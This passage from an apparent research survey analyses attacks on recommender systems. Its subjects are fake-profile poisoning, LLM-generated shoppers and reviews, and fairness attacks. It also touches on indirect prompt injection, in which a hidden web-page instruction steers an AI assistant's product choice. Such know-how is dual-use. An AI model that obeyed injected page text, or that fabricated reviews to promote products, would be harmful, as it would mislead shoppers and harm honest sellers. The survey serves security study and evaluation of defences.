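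*ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, divides attacks into 16 tactics. Most are steps in a break-in, such as reconnaissance, initial access, stealing passwords, moving through the network and stealing data. Someone buying reviews can skip nearly all of these steps, because the shop already lets the public write to its database. Two tactics that do fit are "Resource Development", which covers buying accounts, and "Impact", whose definition mentions business processes that look fine but have been altered to benefit the attacker, as happens when an item is successfully promoted. Still, if the attacker is a customer, a security team that went through the tactics in order might spend most of its time looking for signs of a break-in.

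Recommender research could usefully borrow the maturity labels in MITRE ATLAS, which indicate how much evidence there is that each technique has been used. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) defines "Feasible" as meaning that a technique has worked in a research or academic setting. The labels "Demonstrated" and "Realized" indicate stronger evidence. Similar labels would distinguish bought reviews, which researchers have observed sellers arranging, from attacks that have been run only on a public dataset of film ratings.

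### Three attacks under three schemes

The table compares how several schemes classify the same three attacks: a bought five-star review, an instruction hidden in a web page that an AI assistant reads, and a query whose answer reveals part of another user's history. The placements are inferred from each scheme's definitions.

| Attack | Four stages (Wang, Yu and colleagues) | NIST catalogue (Vassilev and colleagues) | Dimensions of trust (Wang, Cui and colleagues) |
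|---|---|---|---|
| Bought five-star review | Targeted manipulation through data poisoning | Integrity: targeted poisoning | Robustness: data poisoning |
| Hidden instruction to an assistant | No place, unless it enters the training data | Indirect prompt injection, listed under integrity, availability and privacy | Robustness: textual attack, or attack on an agent if it enters memory |
| Query that reveals a user's history | No place | Privacy: reconstruction or membership inference in predictive AI, data extraction in generative AI | Privacy |

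The schemes seem to agree on how to classify bought reviews, but older definitions don't fit them well. Williams defines profile injection as the use of fictitious identities, whereas the reviewers whom Amazon sellers recruit are real shoppers with real accounts. By that definition, buying reviews, the best-documented attack on a shop, isn't profile injection and has an attack size of zero. Nguyen and colleagues use paid raters as a prime example of poisoning, yet elsewhere they describe poisoning as the injection of fake users. The distinction matters in practice because a detector designed to find fake accounts is the wrong tool when the accounts are genuine and only the opinions are false.

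The classifications disagree about whether the hidden instruction is in scope. It is an example of prompt injection, in which a language model treats text in outside content as an instruction. The four-stage scheme covers only attacks that interfere with training, so it leaves out cases where an assistant reads the instruction while choosing a product. The NIST label for the revealing query depends on what kind of AI produced the answer, although the user has lost the same information either way. This is inconvenient for a platform that uses a conventional model to find candidates and a language model to rank them. The classifications also disagree about copying a model, which Vassilev and colleagues count as a privacy compromise and Wang, Cui and colleagues discuss under robustness.

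The five questions avoid most of these difficulties because they don't force an attack into a single category. The bought review promotes an item, requires almost no knowledge, uses one genuine account at a time, and enters through user behaviour before training. The hidden instruction may well have the same goal, but it enters through content and takes effect when the assistant reads it, or later if the assistant stores it. The query extracts data through the recommendations and changes nothing. Because the review and the instruction enter the system differently, they need different defences even if the same seller is behind both.

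### Too much poisoning?

Wang, Gao and colleagues reviewed 45 papers on poisoning, and Wang, Yu and colleagues reviewed 48 on poisoning attacks and 46 on defences. These numbers are weak evidence of how common poisoning is compared with other attacks, because both teams searched for "attack" or "poisoning" together with words for recommendation, kept the papers on poisoning and followed their citations. The surveys' titles state this focus, but a reader who relied on these surveys would get a lopsided picture of the risks. The formula for poisoning gives a similarly lopsided picture, because it has no term for a seller who rewords a description to influence a trained model or for someone who only collects recommendations.

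Researchers have good reasons to study poisoning heavily. Nguyen and colleagues argue that it is a more serious threat than tampering with real users' histories, because poisoning works on a large scale and is lucrative, while tampering usually depends on a flaw in a website. Evidence from outside the laboratory mostly supports them. Bought reviews, streaming bots and networks of fake commenters all create false behaviour that a recommender can learn from.

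Their case for setting aside attacks on finished models is weaker. They call such attacks "largely orthogonal" to poisoning and say, for example, that editing a product listing or a user's browsing history affects that user's current session. This is plausible for a browsing history, but an edited listing can affect every shopper for whom the system considers the product, for as long as the edit stays up. The edit might have no effect on a conventional recommender that ignores the wording, but it could influence an LLM recommender for less than the price of a single bought review.

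The emphasis on poisoning also narrows the choice of defences. Wang, Yu and colleagues divide defences into those that filter the data before training and those that make the training more robust. Both kinds are sensible against fake profiles, but neither checks a web page that an assistant opens after training or limits what a stranger can learn from the recommendations.

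## Fake users and fabricated behaviour

The oldest way to attack a recommender is to open some accounts, make them look like ordinary customers and use them to rate one item dishonestly. Researchers have spent more than twenty years working out how an attacker should fill in those accounts. The early methods can be described in a sentence, while the newest use language models to imitate shoppers. Researchers tested nearly all of these attacks on downloaded datasets, so it is much less clear how well the sophisticated ones would work against a real shop.

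### What goes into a fake profile

*LLM Agent-based Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard structure of a fake profile. The attacker gives the target item the highest possible rating to promote it, or the lowest to demote it. Filler items only make the profile resemble a real user's, and they usually differ between fake accounts. Some attacks also use selected items, a fixed set that all the fake accounts rate, often to connect the target with a particular audience.

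The items around the target do more than disguise the account. Suppose a system predicts a rating by averaging the ratings of the three most similar users, weighted by similarity. A user's three closest neighbours have similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and they gave a film 2, 1 and 2 stars:

$$\frac{0.9\cdot 2+0.8\cdot 1+0.7\cdot 2}{0.9+0.8+0.7}=\frac{4.0}{2.4}\approx 1.67$$

An attacker now adds two profiles whose filler ratings give them a similarity of 0.95 with this user, and both rate the film 5. They displace the two less similar neighbours:

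$$\frac{0.95\cdot 5+0.95\cdot 5+0.9\cdot 2}{0.95+0.95+0.9}=\frac{11.3}{2.8}\approx 4.04$$

Two fake accounts are enough to turn a film this user would probably dislike into a recommendation. A larger neighbourhood greatly reduces their effect. If the system averages 20 neighbours, and the other 18 have a similarity of 0.8 and an average rating of 1.67, the same two fakes only raise the prediction to about 2.1. Many systems also subtract each neighbour's average rating from that neighbour's ratings before combining them. A fake profile that gave everything five stars would then have no effect, so the attacker needs to include some lower filler ratings for the five-star rating to raise the prediction.

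It is hard for an attacker to make fake profiles similar to those of thousands of users whose ratings they can't see. The classic attack methods differ mainly in how much the attacker has to know.

| Attack | Selected items | Filler items | What the attacker needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | Random items, rated around the average for the whole system | The overall average and spread of ratings |
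| Average | None | Random items, each rated around its own average | The average rating of every filler item |
| Bandwagon | Very popular items, with top ratings | As in the random attack | Which items are popular |
| Segment | Items that a chosen audience likes, with top ratings | Random items, with the lowest rating | What that audience likes |

Lam and Riedl compared the random and average attacks in 2004. The average attack did far more damage to the user-based method, because a profile that follows each film's average rating agrees fairly well with many users. The item-based method held up better. Mobasher and colleagues then found that the bandwagon attack was nearly as effective as the average attack, though it required little more than a bestseller list. They also showed that the segment attack worked against the item-based method, which was therefore less safe than it had seemed.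 For example, someone promoting a new horror film gives top marks to that film and to famous horror films, and bottom marks to everything else. The new film's ratings then look like those of the famous ones, so the system recommends it to horror fans, the people most likely to pay for it.

The love/hate attack is an even simpler way to demote an item. Fake users give the target the lowest rating and randomly chosen filler items the highest. The attack requires no knowledge of the data.

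These attacks suited the systems of their time. Gu and colleagues recently tried them against a form of matrix factorisation on three sets of Amazon reviews, with fake users equal to 5% of the genuine ones. The average attack did worse than the random attack on all three, although it requires more knowledge. On books, it put the target in the top 10 recommendations for 6.9% of users, against 10.0% for the random attack. A version of the segment attack that used the most popular books as its selected items reached 18.9%. Knowing each item's average rating helps an attacker when a system looks for similar neighbours, but apparently much less when it trains a model.

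### Choosing the fake data by optimisation

None of the recipes takes account of how the recommender computes its scores. The alternative is to solve the nested problem that defines poisoning, and look for the fake data that does most for the attacker after the platform has trained on it. Tang, Wen and Wang (2020), in *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems*, do this for a system that records only whether a user has interacted with an item. The fake data is then a table $\hat X$ with a row for each fake user and a 1 for every item that user has clicked or bought. Training on this table and the genuine data together gives a model with parameters $\theta^*$. To promote item $t$ to all users, the attacker looks for the table that minimises the loss

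$$L_{\text{adv}}=-\sum_{u}\log\frac{e^{s_{ut}}}{\sum_i e^{s_{ui}}}$$

where $s_{ui}$ is the score the trained model gives item $i$ for genuine user $u$. The fraction approaches 1 when the target's score is far above every other item's, so the loss falls as the target climbs people's lists. A different loss gives a different attack, such as one that makes recommendations worse for a particular group.

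Attackers cannot try every possible table. With 100 fake users and 300 items, each of the 30,000 cells can be 0 or 1, which gives $2^{30{,}000}$ tables, and evaluating each one requires training a model. Attackers usually follow the gradient instead. They work out whether a small increase in each cell would lower the loss, adjust the whole table accordingly, turn the results back into valid entries, retrain the model and repeat.

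In most models the fake data affects real users' scores only through the trained parameters, so the gradient is

$$\frac{dL_{\text{adv}}}{d\hat X}=\frac{\partial L_{\text{adv}}}{\partial \theta^*}\cdot\frac{\partial \theta^*}{\partial \hat X}$$

The last factor measures how the finished model would change if the fake data changed slightly. It is hard to calculate because the model comes from a long training process that has no simple formula.

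Li, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering*, found a way around this for matrix factorisation. When training has finished, the derivative of the training loss is zero for every vector, which gives an equation linking each item's vector to its ratings. Differentiating that equation shows how much one fake rating $\hat r_{vj}$, which fake user $v$ gives to item $j$, moves the item's vector $q_j$:

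$$\frac{\partial q_j}{\partial \hat r_{vj}}=\Big(\lambda I+\sum_{u\ \text{rated}\ j}p_u p_u^{\top}\Big)^{-1}p_v$$

Here $p_u$ and $p_v$ are user vectors, $\lambda$ is the penalty that keeps the numbers small, $I$ is the identity matrix, and the sum covers all the item's raters, including fake users. The sum grows with the number of raters, so each additional rating has less influence. When each vector is a single number, with every user's number and $\lambda$ equal to 1, an extra star moves the item by 1/10 if it has nine raters and by 1/1,000 if it has 999. Obscure items are therefore much easier to promote than popular ones.

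Li and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the data, the algorithm and its settings. They justified this as a worst case, since a system that withstands such an attacker should also withstand a less informed one. On a MovieLens dataset with 138,000 users and 27,000 films, their optimised fake ratings served the attacker's goals better than random ones. But the films each fake user rated were still chosen at random, and a simple statistical test could tell the fake users from real ones. A second version kept the fake profiles close to normal rating habits, which made the attack slightly weaker but let it evade the test. The attacker can also aim for a "light trace", promoting one film while disturbing the other predictions as little as possible.

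Influence functions offer another shortcut. They estimate how the result would change if one training example $z$ counted for slightly more, without retraining the model:

$$\text{change in } L_{\text{adv}}\;\propto\;-\nabla L_{\text{adv}}^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z)$$

Here $\ell(z)$ is the model's training loss on that example, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss, which describes how strongly the rest of the data limits changes to the model. *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems* (2020) uses influence functions to find the users who most affect recommendations of a given target item. The resulting attack outperformed earlier ones in the paper's experiments.

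Tang and colleagues argued that the existing methods left out part of the gradient and so underestimated the threat. Li and colleagues' calculation, for instance, treats the genuine users' vectors as fixed, although the fake data would change those too. The exact method stores the model at every training step and traces the effect of the fake data back through all of them. For a large model this takes too much memory and time to be practical, so Tang and colleagues also tried tracing only the last few steps. On artificial data with 900 genuine users, 100 fake ones and 300 items, the full method put the target in the top 10 for 56.8% of users. Tracing only 5% of the steps still achieved 36.8%. Neither result is good evidence of how well the attack would work on a real platform, because the attacker knew the victim's model and one account in ten was fake.

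### Attacking a model the attacker can't see

An outsider can't compute gradients through a platform's private model, so attackers usually optimise the fake profiles against a surrogate model and hope that they also work on the real system. Tang and colleagues noticed that earlier experiments had used the same model as both surrogate and victim, and warned that the results might not carry over to a different victim model.

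A comparison in *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) suggests that Li and colleagues' optimised attack loses nearly all its advantage over the random recipe when the victim is a neural network instead of matrix factorisation. On a small set of Amazon reviews of musical instruments, the optimised attack put the target in the top 10 for 39.0% of users when the victim used matrix factorisation, against 26.5% for the random recipe. When the victim was a neural network, the figures were 16.3% and 15.0%.

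Researchers have responded partly by designing attacks for other kinds of recommender, including graph-based systems (*Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems*, by Fang, Yang and colleagues) and neural ones (*Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems*, 2021). This helps an attacker who knows what kind of model the platform uses, but attackers don't always know.

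With reinforcement learning, an attacker can learn from the platform itself instead of using a surrogate. A program chooses the items a fake account clicks, one at a time, until the account has a history. The attacker injects a batch of these histories, waits for the platform to retrain, and checks how often the target now appears in recommendations. That count is the reward, and the program becomes more likely to repeat the choices that preceded a high reward. PoisonRec (Song and colleagues, 2020) uses reinforcement learning to attack black-box recommenders. The approach seems well suited to attacking systems that predict a user's next item from the order of recent ones, because the attacker has to choose a sequence and not just a set of items. *Practical Data Poisoning Attack against Next-Item Recommendation* (2020) studies attacks on these systems.

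Gu and colleagues argue that attackers can rarely get regular feedback from a recommender. Even if they can, each round of feedback uses up accounts and time, and the platform may delete the accounts before the attack program has learned much.

### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *IndirectAD*, tried to cut the number of fake users an attack needs from the usual 1% or more of all users to 0.1% or even 0.05%, which is 1,000 or 500 accounts on a platform with a million users. A target item with little natural appeal is hard to promote directly, so in their attack the attacker picks a second item, the trigger, that the intended audience would readily accept, and has the fake users interact with both. As the model learns that the two items go together, it begins to recommend the target to people who like the trigger.

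To find a trigger, the attacker runs one round of optimisation for each candidate on a surrogate model and keeps the candidate that responds best. They then optimise the fake profiles to promote both items at once. Searching a catalogue of 20,679 books took about three and a half hours. Limiting the search to the 500 most popular books cut this to eight minutes and kept more than 95% of the hit ratio.

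Mao and colleagues gave the attacker half of an Amazon books dataset with 21,965 users and allowed ten fake accounts, or 0.1% of the users in that half. In the main test, the attacker targeted a group of readers with similar tastes, and the surrogate was the same kind of model as the victim. The promoted book entered the top 20 for 1.14% of the group, compared with 0% both without an attack and with Tang and colleagues' method. The figure was 0.76% against two other kinds of model. The reported percentages would fit a group of 1,050 readers, in which case 1.14% is 12 people, a modest result but a reasonable one for ten accounts.

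The comparison with Tang and colleagues' method is less reliable than it looks. Their method scored 0% in one test on randomly chosen readers and 0.31% in another that appears to use the same settings, while IndirectAD scored 0.40% and 0.74%. It is also uncertain how small an attack can be and still work. In the smallest attack on MovieLens, which used a single fake user, the hit ratio rose from 5.82% to 6.20%, but two measurements without any attack differed by more than that (5.36% and 5.82%). The trigger idea seems sound, because even triggers chosen by a crude popularity comparison beat direct promotion on the books data.

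Yang, Li and colleagues worked on the quality of the profiles instead. Their attack, RAGAN, starts from the profiles of real users who bought products similar to the target. A neural network generates ratings close to those in the real profiles, and the attacker sets the target's rating to the maximum. To write the accompanying reviews, the program retrieves three genuine reviews that gave the same rating to similar-looking products, preferring detailed ones, and passes them to a language model as examples, with an instruction to write as a particular sort of customer. One resulting review recommends a guitar stand to anyone who, "at my age", struggles to get a guitar out of its case. The attacker then tests how well the fake profiles promote the target on a surrogate recommender and how well a detector can distinguish them from real ones, and uses both results to adjust the generator.

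The dataset of musical instrument reviews had 1,429 users, and the attack added about 43 fake accounts, or 3% of that number. Against matrix factorisation, RAGAN put the target in the top 10 for 63.1% of users. The next best attack, which also generated reviews and came from some of the same researchers, reached 55.3%. LightGCN, a graph-based recommender, was harder to manipulate. RAGAN reached 25.7% against it, compared with 6.0% for the random recipe. Neither recommender uses review text, so the text can only have helped indirectly, by giving the attacker's own models more data to learn from when adjusting the ratings.

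AgentSA, presented by Gu and colleagues in February 2026, is designed for attackers with no access to the platform's data. A language model uses the target product's title and category to generate a profile of someone who would want it, such as a 28-year-old software engineer for a large gaming monitor. The attacker then asks the model whether that person would like the product, replaces the profile if the answer is no, and picks a varied group from the remaining profiles. The model simulates each shopper browsing batches of products, choosing some and reviewing them. To keep the behaviour consistent, the model receives the shopper's most recent actions and the most relevant earlier ones.

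Reviews of filler items also help promote the target item. If a game controller and the target monitor are both good for "deep immersion", the controller's review mentions this, so a recommender that uses review text may connect the two products.

With GPT-4o-mini simulating the shoppers and an attack size of 5%, AgentSA beat the older attacks in most tests. Against matrix factorisation, it reached 18.9% of users on books, practically the same as the segment attack, but 9.3% on pet supplies, where the segment attack reached 11.6%. Against a neural version of matrix factorisation, it came first on all three datasets, reaching 18.9% of users on pet supplies compared with 15.8% for the best older attack.

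The results for recommenders that read reviews are much weaker. In a catalogue of 522 pet products, AgentSA got its target product into the lists of at most 2.7% of users. With ten products in each list, an average product would appear in 1.9% of lists without any attack. The attack did have a small effect, since the target's predicted rating rose.

AgentSA's main advantage may be that it makes plausible fake customers easy to produce. Two detection methods were worse at finding its accounts than those of the other attacks. AgentSA used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and newer models could presumably imitate customers for longer. The attack most affected users with short histories and products that few people had rated.

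### Tests on live services

Two older studies manipulated services that the public was using. *Take This Personally* (Xing, Meng and colleagues, 2013) showed that a third party could "pollute" a person's history on three popular services, which Mao and colleagues identify as YouTube, Google and Amazon. Nguyen and colleagues don't count this attack, profile pollution, as poisoning. It works when someone who is logged in to YouTube, for example, visits a page that the attacker controls. Without the visitor or YouTube noticing, the page makes the visitor's browser send requests that YouTube records as the visitor's own activity.

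This attack uses no fake accounts, so checks on new accounts would not stop it. But each visit to the attacker's page affects only one person, and a website can block the attack by refusing requests that don't come from its own pages.

Yang, Gong and Cai (2017), in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, attacked "people who viewed this also viewed" lists. The system behind such a list keeps a graph whose links record how often people viewed each pair of items together. It recommends the items with the strongest links to the one on the page. An attacker can strengthen the link between a popular product and a target item by repeatedly visiting one and then the other. If the last product on the popular product's list has 400 shared views with it and the target has 10, the attacker needs roughly 390 fake pairs of visits to put the target in that last place, assuming the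 system uses plain counts.

The attacker has to decide which products to target with a limited number of visits. A bestseller's page has more readers, but its recommendation list is harder to enter than an obscure product's. Yang, Gong and Cai treated this choice as an optimisation problem and, according to Mao and colleagues, carried out attacks on YouTube, Amazon, eBay and Yelp. In their comparison of attacks, Yang, Li and colleagues note that the attacker needs only the recommendation lists a site shows for its items, and no data about individual users.

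These two studies are good evidence that large commercial recommenders once learned from fabricated visits, but weaker evidence about today's platforms, which have had nine and thirteen years to respond. They also tested clicks and page views, which are among the easiest signals to fake, rather than carefully optimised profiles. IndirectAD, RAGAN and AgentSA have been run only on stored data, for good reason, since a test on a live shop would mislead customers and harm sellers.

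### Why offline results may not carry over

The most obvious weakness of the offline tests is their size. The table shows one of the main results for each of the three recent attacks and the average number of interactions per item in the dataset.

| Attack | Dataset | Genuine users | Fake users | Interactions per item | Hit ratio | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IndirectAD | Amazon Books | 21,965 | 10 | 8 | 1.1% of a chosen group (top 20) | 0% (Tang and colleagues) |
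| RAGAN | Amazon Musical Instruments | 1,429 | 43 | 11 | 63.1% (top 10) | 55.3% (earlier attack with reviews) |
| AgentSA | Amazon Books, one year | 3,441 | 172 | 12 | 18.9% (top 10) | 18.9% (segment attack) |

In the RAGAN experiment, every fake user gave the target the top rating, so it gained about four times as many ratings as an average instrument has. In the AgentSA experiment, the ratio was almost 15. It isn't surprising that a model recommends an item after it gains so many top ratings, and the random recipe also did fairly well. On a large platform, an attack size of 3% could give the target an even bigger advantage, but it would take hundreds of thousands of accounts. With only 43 accounts there, the target would still have to compete with products that have thousands of genuine buyers. The tests are probably most realistic for a small shop, or for a narrow category where no product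 has many ratings.

These tests also tend to give the attacker more data than a real one would have. RAGAN's main results assume access to all the training data. With half of it, the hit ratio on musical instruments falls only from 63.1% to 57.8%, but half of a dataset is still a fair sample of the same platform's users. Someone who copies reviews from a shop's website gets none of the clicks and searches that the shop also learns from, and Mao and colleagues expect their attack to weaken if the attacker has only data from an unrelated platform.

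Most offline tests have no account checks. Researchers add the fake profiles directly to the training data, and the model trains on them. Mao and colleagues acknowledge this and list the cost of registering accounts, checks on the timing of behaviour, and bot and fraud detection among the obstacles a real attacker would face. AgentSA's shoppers also need the platform to show them products, which Gu and colleagues simulated by showing popular items more often.

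Attack size can also be a misleading measure of cost, because it counts accounts but not what the attacker has to do with them. An average user in IndirectAD's book data has about eight interactions. A profile of that length costs almost nothing if clicks are enough, but $200 if the platform learns mainly from purchases and each item costs $25. At that price, 500 profiles cost $100,000.

Some of the simplifications make attacks look weaker than they would be in practice. People in a stored dataset can't react to a recommendation, so the tests miss the genuine sales that a promoted product attracts, which help keep it near the top. Real attackers can also try again after a failure, or pay real customers, as the Amazon sellers on Facebook did. Many sellers may not find the more advanced methods worth the trouble until platforms get better at stopping the simple ones.

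## Attacks that make recommendations unfair

Most people who create fake profiles want to sell something, but an attacker could also use them to make a recommender serve one group worse than another. Researchers have only recently tested such attacks on recommenders, and the effects they found range from tiny to fairly serious. Attacks and defences with other aims can also make recommendations unfair as a side effect, and that may be the more common problem.

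### The fairness gap

The fairness gap is the absolute difference between two groups' average recommendation quality. If $F(u)$ measures the quality of user $u$'s recommendations, and $G_1$ and $G_2$ are groups such as men and women, then

$$\text{gap}=\left|\frac{1}{|G_1|}\sum_{u\in G_1}F(u)-\frac{1}{|G_2|}\sum_{u\in G_2}F(u)\right|$$

A common choice for $F$ is NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), which is higher when relevant items are nearer the top of the list. A relevant item in position $i$ adds $1/\log_2(i+1)$ to the total, so an item in first place adds 1 and an item in third place adds 0.5. Dividing the total by the highest possible total gives a score between 0 and 1. In offline tests, an item counts as relevant if the user interacted with it in the data held out from training.

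A gap in recommendation quality between groups can arise without prejudice. The MovieLens data contains 4,331 men and 1,709 women, so a collaborative filter has more evidence about what men like. A gap can also be small when recommendations are poor for everyone. If quality is 0.6 for men and 0.4 for women, a platform can close the gap by lowering both to 0.3.

Recommender systems can also be unfair to sellers and creators. *A Deep Dive into Fairness, Bias, Threats, and Privacy in Recommender Systems* (Roy, Ding and colleagues, 2024) calls this a failure of provider fairness, as opposed to consumer fairness. *A Survey on Fairness-aware Recommender Systems* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives examples of both. A system that steers women and ethnic minorities towards loans with higher interest rates is unfair to its users. One online-course platform, where American teachers taught more than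 40% of the courses, rarely recommended courses from the other 73 countries, which is unfair to the teachers there. Researchers usually measure provider fairness by comparing a group's share of the recommendations with its share of the catalogue.

### Why anyone would widen the gap

A competitor might make a platform's recommendations unfair to damage its reputation or get its owner into legal trouble, according to *Fairness Attacks on Recommender Systems* (Wang and Ge, 2026). Anti-discrimination law makes the legal threat credible. *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks* (Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues, 2020) suggests that opponents of a government agency could make its software look unfair to discredit the agency. It adds that some attackers could profit directly, for example by biasing loan decisions in their own favour.

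The motive for this kind of sabotage is plausible but weaker than a seller's motive for posting fake reviews. The seller profits as soon as customers buy, whereas the sabotage succeeds only if a journalist, regulator or court measures the gap and blames the platform. If someone discovers the fake accounts, the platform looks like the victim. Wang and Ge argue that such attacks are likely but give no real example.

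### How Wang and Ge's attack works

The attacker in Wang and Ge's threat model wants to widen the gap between men and women. The attacker doesn't know which model the platform uses (a black-box attack) but can create a fixed number of fake profiles, each with a stated gender and a list of items. The attacker also has some or all of the training data, on the grounds that sites such as Amazon and YouTube show a lot of it to everyone. This assumption is generous, and measuring the gap also requires knowing the gender of the real users, which a shop is unlikely to publish.

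The attacker first builds a surrogate model using matrix factorisation. Because the platform may already be trying to treat men and women equally, the surrogate's training includes a fairness penalty:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L + \lambda\,\left|L_{\text{men}} - L_{\text{women}}\right|$$

$L$ is the ordinary training loss, $L_{\text{men}}$ and $L_{\text{women}}$ are the losses on each group's data, and $\lambda$ sets how much equality matters.

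Reinforcement learning then builds the fake profiles. One policy, a program that chooses probabilistically, picks the items one at a time without repeating any within a profile. Before each choice, a graph network works out how the fake interactions added so far have changed the links between users and items, and a recurrent network tracks the order of the choices. Once the profile is complete, another policy labels it male or female. The attacker periodically retrains the surrogate on the real and fake data. The reward is the surrogate's fairness gap on held-out data, measured with F1, which combines the share of recommended items that are relevant with the share of relevant items that are recommended.

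The gender labels on fake accounts could mislead a recommender with a fairness penalty, though they have no effect on one that ignores gender. Suppose the average loss is 0.40 for men and 0.60 for 220 real women, and an attacker adds 60 fake accounts labelled as women, whose behaviour the model predicts perfectly, with zero loss. The average for women falls to 0.47. If the penalty compares averages, the gap appears to shrink from 0.20 to 0.07, although the real women are no better off.

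### How far the gap widened

Wang and Ge tested the attack on two recommenders: NCF, which combines matrix factorisation with a neural network, and the graph-based LightGCN. They also trained a fairness-aware version of each, with a penalty like the surrogate's. They added 180 fake profiles of 160 films each to MovieLens data on 6,040 users, and 60 fake profiles of 300 songs each to Last.fm music data on 587 users. The table gives NDCG for the top 50 recommendations, multiplied by 100.

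| Dataset | Recommender | Gap before | Gap after | Women's score before | Women's score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | NCF | 0.09 | 0.18 | 5.16 | 5.43 |
| MovieLens | LightGCN | 0.19 | 0.27 | 5.87 | 5.63 |
| MovieLens | NCF, fairness-aware | 0.05 | 0.08 | 4.47 | 4.76 |
| MovieLens | LightGCN, fairness-aware | 0.09 | 0.14 | 6.08 | 5.95 |
| Last.fm | NCF | 0.20 | 2.21 | 24.44 | 21.46 |
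| Last.fm | LightGCN | 2.15 | 4.02 | 23.86 | 19.27 |
| Last.fm | NCF, fairness-aware | 0.05 | 1.25 | 26.13 | 25.44 |
| Last.fm | LightGCN, fairness-aware | 0.13 | 3.41 | 23.87 | 17.67 |

The gap grew in all eight tests, but the changes on MovieLens are tiny. LightGCN's gap rose from 0.19 to 0.27, a rise of 0.0008 on the usual scale from 0 to 1. The average number of relevant films in a woman's 50 recommendations fell from about 0.91 to about 0.86, a loss of one film for every 20 women. With NCF, women's NDCG went up, and the gap widened only because men's went up more. In the fairness-aware version of NCF, women scored higher than men both before and after the attack. All of these results count as successes under the reward, because it depends only on the size of the difference.

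The Last.fm results are more worrying, though the attack was much bigger, with about one fake profile for every ten users. LightGCN's gap rose from 2.15 to 4.02, but its F1 gap, which the attack was designed to widen, rose only from 2.31 to 2.61. The clearest damage was to the fairness-aware LightGCN, where NDCG fell by 26% for women and 11% for men, and the F1 gap rose from 0.93 to 2.49.

Wang and Ge report that the attack increased the NDCG gap of fairness-aware models by 1,260% on average. The average is arithmetically correct but misleading, because two of the four models started with gaps of only 0.05 and 0.13 on Last.fm and account for nearly all of it. The two MovieLens increases were 60% and 56%.

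Chance may also explain some of these results. Wang and Ge give a single value for each result, with no repeated runs, standard deviations or significance tests. Training a recommender involves random choices, and Last.fm has only 220 women. For comparison, they adapted Tang and colleagues' promotion attack and Mehrabi and colleagues' classifier attack to widen the gap. The adapted classifier attack instead narrowed LightGCN's gap on MovieLens from 0.19 to 0.16. If an attack meant to widen the gap can narrow it by 0.03, a rise of 0.03 or 0.05 isn't strong evidence of success. The large Last.fm effects are harder to explain by chance.

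The new attack usually beat the older ones. An exception was NCF on Last.fm, where the adapted promotion attack widened the NDCG gap to 3.04, compared with 2.21 for the new attack. More fake profiles didn't always help. In a separate test on the same model and data, the new attack worked best with 20 profiles, not 60. It also did fairly well when the attacker had only 30% of each user's interactions.

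Fairness training offered limited protection and could make recommendations worse for women. On MovieLens, women got worse recommendations from the fairness-aware NCF with no attack (4.47) than from the ordinary NCF under attack (5.43). On Last.fm, the attacked LightGCN had a smaller gap with fairness training than without it, but women's score was also lower. In both cases, a platform that monitored only the gap would have chosen the version that served women worse.

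### Earlier fairness attacks

Fairness attacks began with classifiers, programs that sort people into categories such as likely or unlikely to reoffend. In *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020) added poisoned examples to data on 6,167 offenders in Florida, choosing examples that would make the classifier too harsh on one group and too lenient on the other. The attack increased unfairness and had a smaller effect on accuracy. An ordinary attack on accuracy did much less harm to fairness, so the two goals seem to need different methods. When the attacker had to use a surrogate model, the results became erratic once poisoned examples exceeded about 20%, and accuracy sometimes fell enough to reveal the attack.

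Mehrabi and colleagues proposed a simpler method, the anchoring attack. The attacker picks a real person, such as a woman with good credit, and adds near-copies of her record to the training data with the opposite label. The classifier then learns to reject women like her.

An attacker who can add enough data can have a very large effect on fairness. *Adversarial Bias* (Chan and Tong, 2025) increased the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions by as much as 0.79, on a scale from 0 to 1. But the attack used as many poisoned examples as real ones and reduced accuracy by up to 42 percentage points, which most organisations would notice.

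These numbers aren't directly comparable with NDCG gaps, but recommenders are probably harder to make unfair than classifiers. Someone poisoning a classifier can write the unfair decision directly into the data. Because no single record in a recommender's data means "give women worse films", the attacker has to disturb the items that women tend to like and hope that men like them less. This is probably easier when the group is small, because the items it likes may have few ratings and so be easier to manipulate.

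In *Robustness in Fairness against Edge-level Perturbations in GNN-based Recommendation*, Boratto, Fabbri and colleagues (2024) ran 108 fairness attacks on graph-based recommenders, including LightGCN. Wang and Ge's later claim that there was no existing work on fairness attacks on recommenders is therefore incorrect. Boratto and colleagues added or deleted links between users and items and measured the effect on men and women, on older and younger users, and on popular and obscure items. In one MovieLens test, the gap between user groups grew by more than 1,000%. Deleting links was more reliable than adding them, and often worked by removing interactions from the group that already got worse recommendations.

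This was more a stress test than a realistic attack. Boratto and colleagues gave the attacker full access to the model and even to the held-out data used to score it. The attacker could also delete other people's purchases, which an outsider can't do. They also changed the links that a trained model uses, without retraining it. Their most useful finding may be that unfairness to users was easier to increase than unfairness to providers. In several tests the most popular fifth of items already received nearly all the recommendations, so an attacker could hardly make them less fair to providers.

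*Adversarial Attacks on Fairness of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) uses a social network's recommender as its motivating example, in which an attacker alters the details and connections of hijacked accounts. *Spattack* (2025) targets chosen subgroups of users in federated training. Wang and Ge's work still seems new in using fake profiles to widen the gap in an ordinary recommender whose model the attacker can't see.

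An attacker can also make a fairness mechanism harm the people it is meant to help. In *Subverting Fair Image Search with Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, Ghosh, Jagielski and Wilson (2022) built an image search engine that reorders its results so that people with light and dark skin appear in fair proportions. They then altered photos, too slightly for people to see, so that software misjudged a person's skin tone or gender. An attacker who controlled 20% of the images for a query increased the unfair advantage of light-skinned men, measured by the attention their positions would attract, by about 30%. The relevance of the results changed by less than 1%, so a check on search quality would not have detected the attack.

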